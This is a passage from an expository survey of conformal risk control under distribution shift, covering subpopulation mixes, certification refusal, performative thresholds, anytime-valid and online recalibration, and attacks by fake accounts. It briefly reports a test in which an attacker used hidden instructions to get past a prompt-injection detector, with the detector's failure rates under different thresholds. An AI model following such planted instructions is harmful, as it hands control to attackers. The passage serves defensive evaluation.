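A platform may know which groups exist but not how common each will be after deployment. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. The risk is the probability that the true label is missing from the set.

The researchers divided images into 26 domains and created 100 test sets, each with a different random mix of domains. They trained a second classifier to predict an image's domain. One version of their method used these predictions to set a threshold for each image. The other averaged the predictions over the whole test set to estimate its mix, and used one threshold for all images.

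Written for losses instead of missed labels, the averaged version chooses the least strict threshold that satisfies

$$\sum_{k}\hat\pi_k\,\frac{\text{sum of losses in domain }k+B}{n_k+1}\;\le\;\alpha ,$$

where $\hat\pi_k$ is the estimated share of domain k in the test set and $n_k$ is its number of calibration images. The method needs no labels for the test images, but the images within each domain must be as difficult as they were in calibration.

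The table gives results for a vision transformer, a common type of image model, with α = 10%. The spread is the standard deviation of the risk across the 100 mixes.

| Method | Strong shifts: average risk | Spread | Milder shifts: average risk | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 9.5% | 2.6 points | 10.1% | 1.1 points |
| Mix inferred for each image | 9.0% | 0.9 points | 9.0% | 0.4 points |
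| Mix averaged over the test set | 8.8% | 0.6 points | 8.8% | 0.3 points |
| True mix known | 8.8% | 0.6 points | 8.8% | 0.3 points |

With ordinary calibration, the risk averaged close to 10%, but 12% was only about one standard deviation above that average. Averaging the predictions worked as well as knowing the true mix. Calibrating for the hardest domain also kept the risk below its limit in every mix, but it made the filter far too strict.

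Wang and colleagues report how often the sets contained the true label but not how large the sets were, so the full loss of usefulness is unknown. The extra strictness shows part of this loss. The rule adds the allowance for an unseen image separately in each domain. With about 75 calibration images per domain, the allowance is 1.3 percentage points, close to the observed shortfall of 1.2. With 15 larger domains, the shortfall was at most half a point for this model. In the feed, the method would therefore have the same limit as separate thresholds, six groups for 4,000 users.

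The theorem for the per-image version is false as stated. Its proof treats an image of uncertain domain as a random draw from each possible domain, but such images may be unusually hard to label.

Suppose half the test images come from an easy domain and half from a hard one, and the classifier cannot identify the domain of 10% of the images from each. For those images, the method uses the threshold for an equal mix, which leaves out the hardest 10% of all images. If these all belong to the hard domain, they are the hardest 20% of that domain, whereas the domain's own threshold would leave out only the hardest 10%. If the hard domain's unidentified images are the next hardest 10%, the method misses them too, and the risk in that domain is 20%. If the easy domain's unidentified images are all easy to label, its risk is 10%, and the overall risk is 15% instead of the promised 10%. The averaged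 version avoids this problem because it uses the same threshold for every image.

When the domains were unlabelled, the researchers gave more weight to calibration images that resembled the test image. This met the target in most but not all mixes, and no theorem supports it. They also used this method to detect wrong answers from the language model Llama-3-8B in changing mixes of trivia and mathematics questions. The share of wrong answers it caught varied less between mixes than with ordinary calibration.

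### Refusing to certify

Liu and colleagues' question-answering system can refuse an operator's request for the two guarantees described earlier, on its error rate and on the share of questions it answers. The method divides questions into groups and estimates how much more common each group has become. It then computes cautious limits, an upper one on the error rate and a lower one on the share answered. It refuses the request if no threshold passes the tests on both limits.

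In the 1,024 simulated settings mentioned earlier, the method certified only eight when it had to estimate the likelihood ratios, so it refused in more than 99% of them. Neither version broke its promise. Methods without such a guarantee certified far more often than they should have:

| Method | Settings certified | Settings with significantly too many failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood ratios | 583 | 0 |
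| Estimated ratios, with a margin for errors | 8 | 0 |
| Estimates used without a safety margin | 1,024 | 662 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| No guarantee on the share answered | 112 | 108 |

The high refusal rate is mainly due to too little data. In one setting with four groups, the exact version certified every time with 16,384 observations, while the version with estimated ratios needed about a million. With a million observations, the estimated-ratio version certified 72% of the time for eight groups and never for sixteen or more. Halving the gap between the required share of answers and the largest feasible share also roughly quadruples the amount of data needed.

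Liu and colleagues also tested a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. They required an error rate of at most 10% with at least 60% of questions answered. The method returned no threshold in any of the 2,000 trials, 1,000 for each of two language models. A later check on the test data suggested that no threshold could have met both conditions. At a 10% error rate, Llama-3-8B could answer only about 5% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%.

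The version without a safety margin reported success for Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of trials, although about 28% of the answers were wrong. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reported success only once, when about 22% were wrong. Refusal prevented these false reports but left the operator with no automatic answers.

A video platform could likewise refuse to promise both a limit on flags and a minimum share of videos kept, but it would still have to show users something. It could fall back on the strictest threshold, which would protect the limit on flags, or on an unfiltered feed, which would protect the number of videos.

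### People who respond to the threshold

The shifts described so far don't depend on the filter's threshold, but others can. Loan applicants may change their behaviour to get past a new approval rule, and users of a feed may flag more when a stricter filter shows them more repeats. Researchers call a prediction system performative when its decisions change the data it predicts.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, handle this by starting with the safest threshold and loosening it in steps. After each step, they collect new data from people who have responded to the current threshold, $\lambda_{t-1}$. The next threshold is the smallest λ that satisfies

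$$\hat R_{t-1}(\lambda)+c+\tau\,(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda)\;\le\;\alpha ,$$

or the current one if that is smaller. Here $\hat R_{t-1}(\lambda)$ is the average loss that those people would have at threshold λ, c is a margin for sampling error, and the last term allows for their response to the change. The procedure stops when a step becomes too small to be worthwhile.

Suppose a feed's threshold is 0.8, α is 0.0015, c is 0.00016 and τ is 0.002. If the measured risk at λ = 0.7 is 0.0010, the left-hand side is 0.00136, which is below α, so the platform can move to 0.7. If the measured risk at λ = 0.6 is 0.0013, the left-hand side is 0.00186, which is above α, so the platform has to deploy 0.7 and see how users react before it can move to 0.6.

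The method assumes that when the threshold moves by d, people's response shifts the distribution of losses by at most γd in Wasserstein distance, so the average loss also changes by at most γd. The platform must choose a τ of at least γ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is usually unknown and suggest estimating its likely range from knowledge of the problem.

If this assumption holds and losses change continuously with the threshold, the risk stays at or below α at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The final risk is also no lower than α − Δα, where Δα is a tolerance the user chooses, so the filter isn't much stricter than necessary. If there is too little data for the chosen tolerance, the procedure returns the safest threshold.

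The researchers tested the method on credit data with simulated responses. A model estimated each applicant's chance of a serious late payment, and the system automatically approved those below a cut-off. Applicants could lower their estimated chance by 0.3 if that was enough to get them approved. The loss was 1 for an approved applicant who later had a serious late payment, and 0 otherwise. (The printed formula has approvals and rejections reversed.)

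With a risk limit of α = 0.3, a tolerance of 0.082 and 2,000 applicants per round, the method kept the final risk below the limit whenever τ was at least γ, which was no more than 1.38. It also did so for some smaller values of τ, such as 0.5. A larger τ led to smaller steps and more rounds. A drawback is that, with this tolerance, the final risk could be as low as 0.218, about 27% below the limit.

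The second experiment used a more realistic population, in which only 6.4% of applicants had serious late payments. Li and colleagues limited the average of the worst 10% of losses to 0.25, with a tolerance of 0.12. Every run ended within the permitted range, but each round needed 10,000 applicants.

The rule is hard to apply to a feed because a platform gets no flags on the videos that its filter removes. The simulation had the outcome for every applicant, even those the system rejected. A platform that starts with the strictest setting shows no new videos, so it collects no flags that could justify loosening the filter. Occasionally showing unfiltered lists would provide some flags, but the users who saw them would be responding to a different feed.

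### Recalibrating as data arrive

A platform that collects flags continuously may want to update its threshold every day, but an ordinary guarantee covers only a single calibration. If each threshold has a 90% chance of keeping the risk below α, the chance that all of them do is lower.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the risk stays at or below α after every update as the calibration set grows. The platform compares the average calibration loss with α minus a margin. When α is at most B/2, the margin for n calibration users is

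$$1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(B-\alpha)\,h_n}{n}},\qquad h_n=2\ln\!\Big(\log_2\frac{n}{m}+1\Big)+\ln\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta},$$

where m is the smallest number of users for which the margin is no larger than α. Before the calibration set reaches that size, the platform has to use the strictest threshold. The margin then shrinks almost as fast as it would for a single calibration, because $h_n$ grows extremely slowly.

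In the running example with δ = 0.1, m is about 3,900. With 4,000 users, the margin takes up almost all of α, and the filter cannot leave any flags. With 400,000 users, the margin is about 0.00023, and the rule allows about 10,150 flags, compared with 11,980 under the ordinary rule. The stronger guarantee is therefore practical for a platform with a large calibration set.

"Anytime" refers to the size of the calibration set, and the guarantee doesn't cover a population that keeps changing. All calibration users must be drawn independently from one distribution. Test users may come from another, but the platform must know exactly how much more or less common each combination of features and flags is among them than among calibration users. It would rarely know this about future flags. If a campaign began in April, adding April's users to March's would also break the assumption of a single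 calibration distribution.

The method can also keep the lowest threshold it has found so far, so the filter only loosens over time. Li and colleagues' procedure never tightens the filter either. Never tightening makes sense when the risk is fixed and more data only improve its estimate, but it is dangerous if users start to flag more.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Another group of methods tightens the filter after an error and loosens it when there are none. The anytime-valid paper credits Gibbs and Candès (2021) with a guarantee of this kind, in which prediction sets reach their target coverage on average over time. A simple version for the feed updates the threshold after each user:

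$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(L_t-\alpha),$$

where $L_t$ is the flagged share of that user's list and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η = 0.01, a user who flags one video in twenty raises the threshold by about 0.0005, and a user who flags nothing lowers it by 0.000015. It takes about 32 users without flags to undo the effect of one flag.

Adding up the updates for T users and rearranging gives

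$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the filter removes everything at λ = 1, the loss there is zero, so the threshold can't rise above 1 + η. Starting from λ = 0, the average loss after a million users is therefore at most about 0.0001 above α. This bound requires no assumption about exchangeability or the type of shift. The platform also needs only the flags on the lists it showed, so it avoids the missing-data problem of the performative method.

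The guarantee is limited to a long-run average, so a good period can offset a bad one. The average also counts every flag as if it were honest. If some users in the stream are fake accounts, and the threshold has settled at a level where some filtering is needed, honest users' long-run risk equals the earlier bound, $(\alpha-\beta\,r_F)/(1-\beta)$. Fake accounts that flag heavily push this risk below α, and those that never flag push it above α. The method will not correct either gap, because the recorded average is exactly on target.

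A filter that reacts quickly is also easy to disturb. With η = 0.01, five accounts that flag their whole lists raise the threshold by 0.05 almost immediately. Returning the threshold to its old level would then take at least 3,300 users without flags. A smaller η would reduce the jump, but the filter would take longer to react to a real change in taste.

### What an attacker can reach

Most of the shifts in these experiments were not adversarial. The researchers drew mixes of images at random or moved from Wikipedia to news, whereas owners of fake accounts can look for the change that does the most damage.

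In one test by Rahman and colleagues, an attacker tried several new kinds of hidden instruction and used the successful one that was hardest to detect. With a single threshold, between 3.6% and 6.5% of target fields contained the attacker's value, above the 2% limit. With separate thresholds, none did.

A harder test removed the copied text that the detector relied on, and the detector then did worse than chance at recognising altered target fields. With a single frozen threshold, the risk averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating separate thresholds on the new attacks lowered the average risk to 0.04%, but the filter then changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields.

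These attackers had no control over the calibration data, and the benchmark correctly labelled every field they had changed, so recalibrating on new attacks gave the filter accurate information. Fake accounts in a feed supply some of the calibration data, so recalibrating after a campaign adds more of their flags to it. We should therefore not expect the good results for recalibration to hold for feeds.

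Attackers can also exploit methods that infer the test mix, because fake accounts can distort the mix without flagging anything. In the earlier example, newcomers are 10% of users and have an unfiltered risk of 0.0065, compared with 0.0015 for established users. Suppose the platform has clean calibration data for both groups, but 5% of the accounts it serves are fakes that look like newcomers. It would then estimate the newcomers' share at 14.5% and the unfiltered risk at 0.0022 instead of 0.0020. If the calibration set were large and the filter cut everyone's risk by the same percentage, honest users' risk would fall to about 0.00135, which is 10% below α. If the fakes looked like established users instead, honest users' risk would be about 0.00152. The damage is small in both cases because the two groups' risks are not far apart.

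An attacker can also change behaviour inside a group without changing its visible features. Liu and colleagues simulated this kind of shift by making riskier cases more common within the groups that their method used for its estimates. The method could not detect the change and eventually certified false guarantees, while the version with exact ratios remained valid. Hired flaggers would cause the same problem for a platform that weights its users by their visible features.

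Separate thresholds could still contain a campaign, since flags from one group don't affect another group's filter. This works only if attackers can't easily choose which group their accounts belong to. Account age is harder to manipulate than a language setting, which anyone can change in seconds, although an attacker might buy an old account.
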